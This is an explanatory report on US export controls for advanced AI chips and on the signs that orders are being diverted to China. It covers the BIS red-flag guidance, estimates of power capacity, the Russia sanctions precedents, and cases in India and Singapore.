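# Large AI chip orders from countries without evident AI demand as a warning sign of diversion

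## How AI chips are sold and why an unusual order is informative

AI chips are processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Most ship inside servers that typically hold four to eight chips each. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, but some of those chips still reach China through buyers elsewhere. This is called diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared and allowed. Diverted chips are sometimes bought in a country where few organisations could use them and then sent on, so a sudden large order from such a country is a possible sign of diversion. The strength of that sign depends on who sees the order and how often honest buyers place similar ones.

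### The controls and the demand they create

The controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and computers containing them. BIS issued a follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a year later. The 2022 threshold was roughly the level of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, in both computing power and interconnect, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower interconnect for the Chinese market, according to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

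Sellers need a licence to ship AI chips to China. Since 17 November 2023 they have also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the company itself operates elsewhere. Without the second requirement, Chinese companies could buy freely through their offices abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The embargo list covers more than 20 countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). A diverter therefore needs a buyer that is outside China and does not look Chinese-owned.

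In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the deal's legal basis. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which BIS reviews licence applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the change applies to the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

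The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its export rules in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the agency says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so that those companies cannot remotely use chips they may not import.

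It also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the November rule took effect on the 19th and restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries. Outside those groups and the five named countries, the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement. No official has to approve such an order before it ships, so the seller is the first person who could notice that it is unusual.

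Strong Chinese demand for AI chips gives buyers a reason to go through third countries. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird pointed to Chinese technology companies that had just ordered $5 billion worth of the slower chips they could still buy legally, and to waits of more than half a year for some orders. They expected the incentive to grow, because a fixed performance threshold falls further behind the best chips every year. Legal sales of the H200 may reduce the incentive, but not for buyers who want more powerful chips.

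Buying in bulk also appears to be cheaper for a diverter than buying in small lots. Grunewald and Aird estimated that a diverter who ordered through a working cloud company would get about 3% less computing per dollar than an ordinary buyer, counting the costs of smuggling but no profit. A diverter who bought in small lots through many shell companies would get about 20% less. The ranges around both figures are wide and overlap heavily, but the difference is plausible because one large purchase needs fewer companies, shipments and lies. This is a reason to expect some diverters to risk a large order despite the attention it attracts.

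### From chip designer to end user

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies, mainly Taiwan's TSMC, manufacture them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes by which a chip then reaches its end user, the organisation that operates it. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which put Nvidia's chips into their own branded machines. A third group buys through distributors and resellers. Distributors are wholesalers that supply resellers and rarely deal with end customers themselves. Only a few are large, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex. Resellers, which sell to the end customers, are numerous, mostly small and scattered around the world.

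Diverters who want large volumes have few ways around these channels. Grunewald and Aird thought neither second-hand sales nor theft would scale, because owners keep using chips that are near the cutting edge and thieves get caught. They estimated a chance of about 80% that anyone wanting more than 25,000 Nvidia chips a year would have to get them from Nvidia, from server builders or from many distributors at once. Complete servers suit diverters better than loose chips because they are ready for a data centre and already contain the interconnect parts, which were scarce at the time. Large-scale diversion therefore usually begins with an ordinary-looking purchase order that someone in the trade has read.

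How much Nvidia knows about a buyer varies a good deal. Grunewald and Aird spoke to a former employee of an AI chip company and to a person who had helped to place a large order for Nvidia chips. They concluded that Nvidia decides which customers get chips and when, even if the customer orders from a server builder. Cloud companies often negotiate with Nvidia directly, although the purchase order probably goes to a partner, and Nvidia sometimes wants to know whom a cloud company intends to serve. But a purchase from a distributor involves little or no contact with Nvidia. These accounts come from 2023, when chips were short and Nvidia had a commercial reason to examine every buyer closely. It may examine buyers less closely when it has chips to spare.

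| Party | What it can see of an order | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Direct orders, and large orders placed with server builders, across all countries | The customer behind a sale by a distributor or reseller |
| Server builder | Its own customer, the number of servers, the delivery address | The same customer's orders with other builders |
| Distributor | Orders from many resellers in a region | The end user |
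| Reseller | The company that signs the contract, sometimes its staff and premises | Whether the order is unusual for the country, and who stands behind the buyer |
| BIS | Quantities and declared end users in licence applications and export filings | How many chips a data centre holds today |

Companies at opposite ends of the supply chain tend to hold the two kinds of knowledge needed to recognize an odd order. Nvidia has the figures to notice that a country's purchases have jumped, but when it sells through a distributor, it may never learn who the customer is. The reseller has met the customer but has little to compare the order with. If a buyer splits one purchase evenly among three server builders, each sees only a third of it, which may look reasonable, and only the chip designer is well placed to add the parts together. BIS has a broad view of declared shipments, but Avellar and Grunewald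 note that its records total past shipments and do not show what is at a site now.

### What makes a country "non-producing"

A non-producing country makes no AI chips and has no large AI developers or cloud companies to explain big purchases. Hardly any country makes AI chips, so whether a country fits this definition depends almost entirely on the second condition, which requires a judgement about how much demand for chips to expect from a country.

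Grunewald and Aird made that judgement systematically in 2023, and in doing so gave an early statement of the warning sign: large orders from unexpected countries are "an obvious red flag for AI chip makers". They had no figures for imports of AI chips as such, so they used four substitutes:

- the value of office and telecommunications equipment a country imports;
- private investment in AI;
- the number of data centres, counted from the sites of Google and Amazon;
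- the number of official Nvidia and AMD distributors.

Laos and Pakistan had no distributors, and Kazakhstan had one. The two researchers rated all three "not feasible" as places to buy chips quietly, because a big order there would stand out. They expected that if tiny companies in Laos suddenly ordered H100s, Nvidia would check those buyers more strictly or BIS would open an investigation. The researchers also described how a jump in total exports to a country such as Vietnam could lead American agencies to assign more people to combat smuggling through it.

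The substitute measures can mislead. Saudi Arabia, like Laos, had no distributors, but it had just ordered at least 3,000 H100s and planned to develop its own language models, so Grunewald and Aird rated it a place where a large order would not be very surprising. Most of the data were also old, with trade and investment figures from 2021 used in a study that looked ahead to 2025. A single government programme or foreign investor with a construction permit can turn a country with no visible demand into a large customer within a couple of years, so a seller relying on an old list may suspect the wrong buyers.

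If large orders stand out in Laos, a sensible diverter will buy somewhere else. Grunewald and Aird accordingly ranked expected demand as the most important thing a smuggler would look for in a country. Their list of the most likely routes included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, four of the five countries for which BIS introduced licences in 2026. These countries have real data centres and customers. Singapore led Southeast Asia in 2022 with 1,157 start-ups that had raised more than $1 million, and Indonesia had one of the region's largest cloud markets. In such countries a seller learns little from the label "non-producing", and it is more useful to check whether the order fits the company that placed it.

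### How much an unexpected order should change one's mind

A seller can estimate roughly how many chips a country or customer could use by looking at its data centres, its electricity supply, its past purchases, and the AI companies that might rent the machines. An order ten times larger than that estimate needs an explanation, and diversion is one of several possible explanations. The buyer may instead be a new cloud company with foreign backing, a ministry with a national AI plan, or a regional office ordering for data centres in other countries.

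Some invented numbers show how informative this sign can be. Suppose that 2% of large new orders end in diversion, and that a surge without visible demand accompanies 60% of the diverted orders and 3% of the honest ones. Of 10,000 large orders, 200 are then diverted and 9,800 are honest. The surge accompanies 120 of the diverted orders and 294 of the honest ones, so the chance that an order with this sign ends in diversion is 120 out of 414, or about 29%.

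The same calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds of diversion are 2 to 98. The sign is 20 times as likely with diversion as without it (60% divided by 3%), so the odds rise to 40 to 98, which is again a 29% chance. If a second sign appears that is 10 times as likely with diversion, such as a buyer who cannot name the building where the servers will go, the odds become 400 to 98, and the chance of diversion rises to about 80%.

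At 29%, the probability of diversion is nearly fifteen times what it was at the start, but the customer is still more likely than not to be honest. Refusing every such order would turn away 294 honest buyers to stop 120 diverters, while asking each buyer a few questions would take the seller some time. A surge therefore justifies an inquiry, which American rules require, but does not prove guilt. Both approaches would miss the 80 diverted orders that came without a surge.

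The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If only one large order in 200 ends in diversion, the first sign raises the chance to 9% instead of 29%. If the original diversion rate holds but the country is in the middle of a data-centre boom, so that 10% of honest orders also look like unexplained surges, the chance is 11%. The same order can therefore deserve quite different treatment depending on the country and the year.

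The jump to 80% also depends on the second sign being independent of the first. Suppose the second sign is that the buyer was founded three months ago. This is not independent of a surge in orders, because honest new cloud companies often place large orders with no purchase history. Multiplying by ten would therefore count part of the same evidence twice. The best second sign comes from an unrelated source, such as the buyer's electricity use.

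### Converting chips into megawatts

A running AI server needs a large and predictable amount of power. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, a guide for customers installing its eight-chip DGX H100 server, gives a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) per machine. According to the guide, these servers run at or near their peak continuously under AI workloads, so buyers cannot argue that normal use is much lower.

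An order for 8,000 H100s would fill 1,000 servers, with eight chips in each. At 10.2 kW per server, they would need 10.2 megawatts (MW). Adding 25% for cooling and other overhead brings the total to 12.75 MW, or roughly 1.6 kW per chip, which is a handy figure for checking a claim mentally.

The 25% is an assumption, and a low one. In Nvidia's example of a 127-server installation, the servers account for just under 90% of the equipment's heat output, and storage, switches and management machines account for the rest. At that ratio, 1,000 servers would come with about 1.2 MW of supporting equipment, for a total of about 11.4 MW before cooling. If cooling and electrical losses added 30%, the site would need nearly 15 MW. The lower figure of 12.8 MW is the right one for a first check, since a site that cannot supply that much cannot supply 15 MW either. Other chips draw different amounts of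 power, so the calculation has to start from the rating of the server ordered.

The guide's figures can also be used to check floor space. Nvidia recommends four of these servers to a rack, which then draws 40.8 kW. An order of 1,000 servers fills 250 racks at that density. If the building's power or cooling cannot support it, the order needs more racks, up to 1,000 with one server each. The servers ship one to a pallet at about 191 kilograms each, so the customer needs a loading area and secure storage for 1,000 pallets weighing about 190 tonnes in total. A seller can reasonably ask about all of this before shipping, and a customer who is building a data centre will have the answers because its own engineers will already have needed them.

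Suppose the customer names a site with 5 MW available. By the same arithmetic, that site can run about 3,100 H100s. The other 4,900 are a capacity gap, the difference between the chips a customer has bought and the chips its data centres hold or could run. The gap may be innocent, because the customer may have a second site or may have ordered early, since chips and electrical transformers both take months to arrive. But then the customer should be able to say which warehouse holds the spare servers and when the power to run them is due.

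## The American red-flag rules for AI chip sellers

If an AI chip order needs no licence, American law lets a company fill it even when the buyer's country has little AI industry, but the company may not ignore signs that the chips will end up somewhere else. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, prohibit a seller from proceeding with a transaction if it knows that a violation is about to occur, and a seller that deliberately avoided finding out can count as having known. BIS calls a fact that should make a seller suspicious a "red flag", and a seller that notices one must inquire before shipping.

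The basic text is BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an appendix to the EAR dating from 1996. It explains how a seller should behave and lists 29 red flags, many of which describe a customer's conduct and could apply to any product. Examples include offering cash for a very expensive item, declining routine installation and training, and naming a freight forwarder as the final destination.

### Goods that do not fit the buyer or the country

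Some of the red flags involve goods that don't fit the buyer or the destination. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, which don't match its line of business. BIS also warns sellers about a product that is "incompatible with the technical level of the country" receiving it, such as semiconductor manufacturing equipment going to a country without an electronics industry. This second red flag is the closest precedent for the warning sign about AI chips.

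The red flag about a country's technical level fits AI chips only loosely. Chip-making equipment is nearly useless without trained engineers and specialised suppliers nearby, whereas an AI server needs electricity, cooling, a good network connection and a few technicians, and its users can be on another continent. A country with no AI developers may therefore have the technical level to run a large data centre. The red flag also concerns whether a country could use a product at all, and has little to do with quantity. A university in Laos could sensibly run one AI server, and an order for 1,000 of them would be no more advanced technically. A more general phrase in the guidance, "inconsistent with the needs of the purchaser", does cover the quantity ordered, but it refers to the purchaser's needs and not the country's.

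BIS has one red flag that compares the size of an order with what a country could use, but it applies only to parts for military equipment and spacecraft. If a seller receives an order for enough parts to service a hundred machines of some type, and knows that the destination country has two or none, BIS treats the order as a red flag even if the parts need no licence for that country. Comparing an order for 8,000 H100s with a country's data centres follows the same reasoning, but it is harder to do well because data-centre capacity can grow quickly, whereas a country's stock of military aircraft is fairly well known and changes slowly.

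A newer red flag on the list is an order whose final owner or user is uncertain, such as a distributor's order for equipment it would never operate itself. BIS names advanced computing items among the goods whose seller would typically know the user, so a reseller of AI servers cannot easily argue that anonymous end customers are normal in its trade.

### Knowledge and the duty to inquire

Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS can infer such awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, this standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and matches the one in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law against bribing foreign officials that prosecutors have enforced for decades.

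A seller that has seen no red flags may generally rely on what the customer tells it, unless the EAR expressly require a check. If there is a red flag, the seller has to ask about the end use, the end user and the final country, and judge whether the answers explain the suspicious fact. It may ship if they do. Otherwise it should either drop the sale or give BIS the information, for example by applying for a licence. If it ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having known of the violation.

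The customer in the previous section ordered 8,000 H100s for a site that could run only 3,100. The order does not fit its apparent needs, so the seller has to ask where the rest will go. A lease on a second building and a letter from the electricity company would probably be enough evidence. If the customer replies that it "is still looking at locations", the seller has to keep asking or stop the sale.

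The legal standard depends partly on how a seller responds to a warning sign, not only on the probability of diversion. In the invented example in the previous section, a surge without visible demand raised the chance of diversion to 29%, which few people would call a high probability. But a seller that noticed the surge and chose not to ask about it has disregarded a known fact, and BIS may infer knowledge from that. A seller that asked and was deceived by convincing documents is in a much better position, even if its chips also end up in China.

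A firm's duty to inquire arises from information that comes to it, so the same order can require one company to inquire but not another. A jump in a country's purchases may be a red flag for Nvidia but not for a reseller that has never had national figures.

Deliberately staying ignorant, which BIS calls self-blinding, does not protect a company. BIS gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss where the goods will really go. Such a policy would usually count against the company in an enforcement case. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge. If a salesperson visits a buyer and finds an empty office, the company may be liable even if its compliance department never heard about the visit.

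The rules are less clear on whether a company must look for patterns in data it already has. Supplement No. 3 forbids companies from cutting off information that arrives in the normal course of business, but it does not explicitly require them to add up sales by country. However, BIS expects companies to have procedures for bringing such information to senior officials, and warns that failing to set them up could be a form of self-blinding. A chip designer that tracks sales by country for its investors but never shows the figures to its compliance staff would have a hard time defending that.

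All this is guidance on how to meet a legal standard, and the supplement states that it does not change or interpret the EAR. BIS (2004) proposed deleting that statement, which is still in the supplement, and giving the red flags a formal role in a safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect exporters who followed them.

### How surges in trade with Russia's neighbours became evidence

Supplement No. 3 has no red flag for a sudden increase in a customer's purchases. That warning sign entered American guidance through the controls on Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of electronics and many other goods to Russia, and Russian buyers turned to companies in third countries. BIS and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency that collects reports of suspicious payments, issued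 joint alerts to banks in June 2022 and May 2023.

The later alert, which the agency summarises in FinCEN's *Supplemental Alert*, added nine customs codes for goods that Russia especially wanted. BIS had looked at American export data for those codes and found suspicious patterns among importers in countries outside the coalition that applied similar controls. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, an importer deserved a closer look if it:

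- had received no American exports before 24 February 2022;
- had received exports before then, but none under the nine codes;
- had received goods under the nine codes, and then ordered significantly more.

According to Money Laundering News, the alert's red flags also include a company outside the coalition that was incorporated after the invasion began on 24 February 2022 and buys defence goods or goods with both civilian and military uses.

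These patterns are informative because of their timing. The needs of buyers in Russia changed suddenly in February 2022, while those of an electronics importer in Kyrgyzstan did not. An importer that started buying listed components that spring was therefore much more likely to be serving Russia than one that had bought them for years.

Some of the growth had innocent causes. Many Russian professionals and companies moved to Armenia, Kazakhstan and other neighbours in 2022, and they needed computers and phones there. Economists can separate this demand from diversion by comparing goods under sanctions with other goods. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), a study by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, compared exports from the European Union, Britain and the United States to the Caucasus and Central Asia before and after the invasion. It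 found that exports of sanctioned goods to several of Russia's neighbours rose by more than exports of other goods, which general growth in local demand would not explain.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that a country's monthly imports of unsanctioned goods rise from $10 million to $15 million after the invasion, while its imports of sanctioned goods rise from $10 million to $30 million. If sanctioned goods had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have reached $15 million. The obvious explanation for the remaining $15 million is re-export to Russia. The calculation assumes that both groups of goods would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is never exactly true.

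Something similar would be useful for AI chips. A country that is building data centres also imports transformers, cooling equipment and network switches. If a country's purchases of AI servers jump but those of the other equipment do not, the servers may be going elsewhere. This comparison would not identify the company responsible, so a seller would still have to examine individual customers.

In the Russian case, the American government also acted against individual companies. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that BIS added 71 organisations in Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Russia to its Entity List on 19 May 2023, the day of the second alert. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list. In later guidance to banks, BIS recommended checking customers against lists, based on public trade data, of firms that had shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. A match was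 a reason to look for further signs of evasion, not proof of it. JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* describes similar advice from BIS to exporters and universities.

### The Indian pharmaceutical company

This trade also included AI servers. In October 2024 Bloomberg News reported, from commercial trade records, that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had sent 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August of that year. Each server holds eight AI chips, or about 8,900 in total, which would need around 14 MW if they were H100s.

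India has a large technology industry and many plausible customers for AI servers, so an order of this size would not stand out in national figures. But the order did not fit the buyer's business, much as in the example of the bakery and the lasers. Drug companies do use AI in research, and a few dozen servers might have been reasonable, but more than a thousand would be a very large cluster for a company whose main business was medicines.

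The case also shows that the business test helps only a seller that learns who the actual buyer is. If a pharmaceutical company buys through a technology distributor, the server builder may see only the distributor, whose line of business fits the order.

### The guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS brought these ideas together for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. At the same time, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a decision that left sellers to do more of the work of spotting suspicious orders. The guidance adds eleven red flags to those in Supplement No. 3 and lists seven checks for sellers to carry out.

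| Subject | Facts that BIS treats as red flags |
|---|---|
| Purchase history | The customer bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or bought significantly more afterwards |
| Line of business | The goods are consigned to a firm, such as a freight forwarder or mail centre, that would not normally need many AI chips |
| Address and public presence | A home address with no other site for a large order; a virtual office; an address shared with a blacklisted party; almost no presence online |
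| Ownership | The seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Destination | The purchaser's address is in a country group for which AI chips need a licence |
| Site | The installation address is unknown, or the data centre cannot affirm that it has enough power, cooling or space |
| Cloud users | A company that rents out computing cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China |

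None of the eleven red flags is a country's lack of AI demand. A seller that suspects an order because the country has no AI industry has to justify the suspicion by combining the tests of the customer, the site and the destination with the older wording about a country's technical level.

The tests of purchase history closely follow the Russian model, but they use October 2022, the month of the first AI chip controls, instead of February 2022. This makes them much weaker, because most honest buyers either entered the market after October 2022 or bought far more from then on. Nvidia's H100 reached customers in quantity only around that time, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a worldwide rush for AI chips. Together, the two tests flag every customer except those that already had such chips and did not greatly increase their purchases.

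Suppose 95% of diverted orders and 85% of honest ones meet one of these two tests. Meeting one would then raise the odds of diversion by only about 12%, whereas the surge in the previous section's example multiplied them by twenty. The guidance also doesn't define a "significant increase" with a figure. A seller could make the test more useful by comparing a customer's growth with that of similar companies in the same country, which would restore something like the control group in the Russian study.

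A mismatch between the customer's business and the order is a stronger warning sign, because it is less common among honest buyers. One of the BIS red flags concerns recipients such as banks, logistics companies and shops that do not sell electronics, and BIS also tells sellers to check whether any customer's line of business fits its order. However, a business description is easy to change. A company founded for diversion can call itself a cloud provider from its first day, and its order will then match its stated business.

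The destination test covers countries in EAR groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from a few close partners. These groups contain countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns or are under arms embargoes, and they only partly overlap with the countries that lack AI demand. Kazakhstan and Laos are in D:1 and Pakistan is in D:4, so exports to all three countries where Grunewald and Aird thought a large order would stand out most require a licence. The seller's own judgement matters more for orders from countries outside the groups.

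The red flag about a data centre's infrastructure is the most useful of the new ones for judging a large order, because it concerns physical facts that are hard to fake. A seller can compare the power that the servers need, calculated as in the previous section, with what the building can supply. But as BIS wrote it, the red flag arises when a data centre "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the infrastructure, so a dishonest operator can avoid it by lying. Even an honest affirmation can mislead, because a data centre with 12 MW of spare capacity could truthfully tell three sellers that it has room for a 10 MW order if each asks only about its own servers. A better question is how much capacity will be left after the customer installs all the other equipment it has on order.

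### What BIS tells sellers to check

The seven checks apply to new customers and to companies that rent out computing power, especially those outside country group A:1, which consists mostly of American allies and partners. BIS tells sellers to find out when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, who will use the chips and for what. Sellers should also tell customers that the goods fall under American export rules, and obtain a certificate that names the parties to the transaction and the intended use. If the customer is not the end user, BIS suggests recording the end user's name and address, and asking whether the customer will keep the chips, hold them in stock, resell them or rent them out. BIS adds that a customer's refusal to attest to such details may be a red flag.

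Sellers should also request a written statement from the data centre confirming that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site can run the type of server on order. Because this statement can be false, BIS describes it as best practice for suppliers to visit the data centre or have an independent certified auditor confirm the statement. A visit can show whether the building exists and has power and cooling, but it is much weaker evidence of what will happen to the servers six months later.

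Finally, BIS tells sellers to determine whether a data centre can run more than 10 MW of servers containing advanced chips, and to scrutinise sites at or above that level more closely. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 6,000 to 8,000 H100s, depending on whether the figure includes cooling. BIS is concerned that such a site could train AI models for companies based in China or other countries of concern, where the models might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

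The infrastructure red flag applies to sites with too little power, while the 10 MW check applies to sites with plenty. Too little power suggests that the chips will physically go elsewhere, but a well-powered site may keep every chip and still serve a Chinese customer over the internet. A new data centre in a country with little AI demand can therefore resolve a seller's doubts about capacity while raising the question of who will use the computing power.

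Chips can also be diverted through small sites. A diverter could order 2,000 chips for a 4 MW data centre, which could run them all, and ship them elsewhere after the inspection. BIS's threshold shows sellers where to look hardest, but the other checks still apply below it.

### Changes in 2026

The May 2025 guidance remained the main list of warning signs into 2026. In February, Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* still treated it as a statement of the checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects. The larger changes came through regulations. A BIS rule of November 2026 requires chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct or indirect ownership by persons in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The 2025 guidance had only recommended such checks.

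The rule also sets a new threshold for remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or parents in those countries. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers, which would draw around 1.2 MW, so a data centre far below the 10 MW mark can exceed it. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by spreading the chips over connected buildings.

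Until then, the rules had largely not covered sales of remote access. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2025, BIS could act only through its controls on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, which apply only if the seller knows that the AI models will serve those purposes. The new rule applies even if the seller knows only that a large amount of computing power will go to a company from one of the listed countries.

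The November rule also makes the country a factor again. Besides the five countries for which licences are now required, the Secretary of Commerce can designate others. BIS also plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with new licence requirements or restrictions on imports from them. BIS says its concern in both cases is diversion, and a country's lack of AI demand is still not a criterion.

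### Penalties for ignoring red flags

Two settlements show how BIS applies the knowledge standard, although neither concerned AI chips. In August 2024 BIS settled with an American company for $5.8 million over goods that ended up in drone-related uses. According to Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance*, the case included items that are not on the American control list and can normally go to most buyers without a licence. They needed one here because the company knew of the end use or was aware of a high probability of it.

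In July 2025 the Justice Department and BIS announced a $140 million resolution with Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, over exports to China. Cadence pleaded guilty. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, stresses that the BIS settlement depended on what the company had reason to know, not only on what it knew. He sees this as part of a shift to much larger penalties. Two cases involving different goods and conduct are weak evidence of a trend, but they show that a company can pay heavily for facts it should have followed up. Neither case shows how BIS would treat a seller whose only failing was ignoring an unexplained surge in orders.

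Other lawyers also expect stricter enforcement. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* describes the May 2025 documents as preparation for it. Thea Kendler, a former BIS official, warned that even companies that neither sell nor use AI chips could accidentally help with a violation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official Chip Guidance Signals Significant Increase in Compliance Expectations* (2025).

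A seller that is unsure whether it has found a red flag can still call BIS on the telephone numbers in Supplement No. 3, but BIS may be less helpful than it used to be. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Sellers are therefore likely to make more of these judgements on their own and to face larger penalties if they get them wrong.

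## Singapore and Malaysia: surges in sales and import figures

People checking whether a country is buying suspiciously many AI chips usually start with a chip company's revenue by country or with customs statistics. In early 2025, these figures drew attention to Singapore and Malaysia. Nvidia's accounts made Singapore look like the company's second-largest market, and Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia more than quadrupled in a year. The Singapore figure mostly reflected where companies receive their invoices. The Malaysian figure reflected actual shipments, but a building boom and a rush to buy before new American rules could explain the increase as well as diversion could.

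### Billing and shipping in Singapore

Nvidia had about $130 billion in revenue in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. Its annual report divided this revenue by where the company billed customers. Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, gives the breakdown as $61.3 billion for the United States, $23.7 billion for Singapore, $20.6 billion for Taiwan and $17.1 billion for China. Singapore's share was 18.1%, which is unusually large for a city-state of about six million people.

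By a rough calculation, Singapore could hardly have installed so much equipment. The Dell servers that Shreya Life Sciences sent to Russia, described in the previous section, cost about $270,000 each. At that price, $23.7 billion would buy nearly 88,000 servers, which would need about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) with cooling, or roughly a sixth of Singapore's average electricity demand. Anyone who mistook the billing figure for deliveries would conclude that most of the chips had gone somewhere else, and would naturally suspect diversion to China.

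Nvidia says that customers mainly use Singapore for centralised invoicing and that shipments to the country came to less than 2% of its revenue, or under $2.6 billion. By that figure, Nvidia itself sent most of what it billed to Singapore, at least $21 billion worth, directly to other countries.

Central invoicing is common among multinational companies. A company with data centres in several countries may place its orders through one regional office, which signs the contract and pays the invoice, while the goods ship directly from the factory to the sites. If an office in Singapore orders $500 million of equipment, with $300 million going to Japan and $200 million to Australia, a table of revenue by billing location would list all $500 million under Singapore, while a table by destination would list none of it there.

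Billing figures can also understate the value of the chips that reach a country. If Nvidia bills a server builder in Taiwan for chips and the builder sells the finished servers to a customer in Singapore, the billing table lists the revenue under Taiwan. The chips that arrive in a country may therefore be worth more or less than the amount billed there.

The distinction mattered in early 2025 because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a free assistant that January that made many Americans doubt the export controls were working. American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter to the national security adviser, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). They wanted strict licensing for countries that would not act against shipments to China. In February the Singaporean minister Tan See Leng replied that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of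 Nvidia's revenue, as TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reported. Tan said the main users were large companies and the government. His ceiling of 1% is compatible with Nvidia's of 2%, and either one removes most of the apparent surge.

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters instead of by billing location, and it recalculated earlier years the same way. The change raised China's total for fiscal 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, so customers headquartered in China bought about $8 billion more than Nvidia billed there. The difference doesn't measure diversion, because some of those customers build computers for sale around the world and Nvidia also sold products that Chinese companies could lawfully buy. But the headquarters figure is more useful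 than the billing figure for identifying buyers, because it counts a regional purchasing office's orders under the parent company's location.

The low shipping figure does not rule out diversion by companies in Singapore. A dishonest buyer there can have servers sent directly to another country, or pass them through the port without selling them locally. It can also buy from a server builder instead of Nvidia, in which case the sale may not appear in Nvidia's Singapore revenue. Singapore prosecutors describe a trade of this kind.

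### The Singapore server prosecution

Singapore's police and customs began investigating several server buyers in February 2025. AsiaOne reports that they acted on an anonymous tip about servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, that were going to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown destination. The home affairs minister said the tip did not come from any government. On 27 February prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei Zhaolun, the chief executive of Aperia International; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the case had an estimated value of US$390 million.

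At the prices of the Shreya servers, that sum would buy about 1,400 machines, or 11,600 AI chips if each held eight. It equals 0.3% of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue, so an analyst could have studied the national figures closely and missed it.

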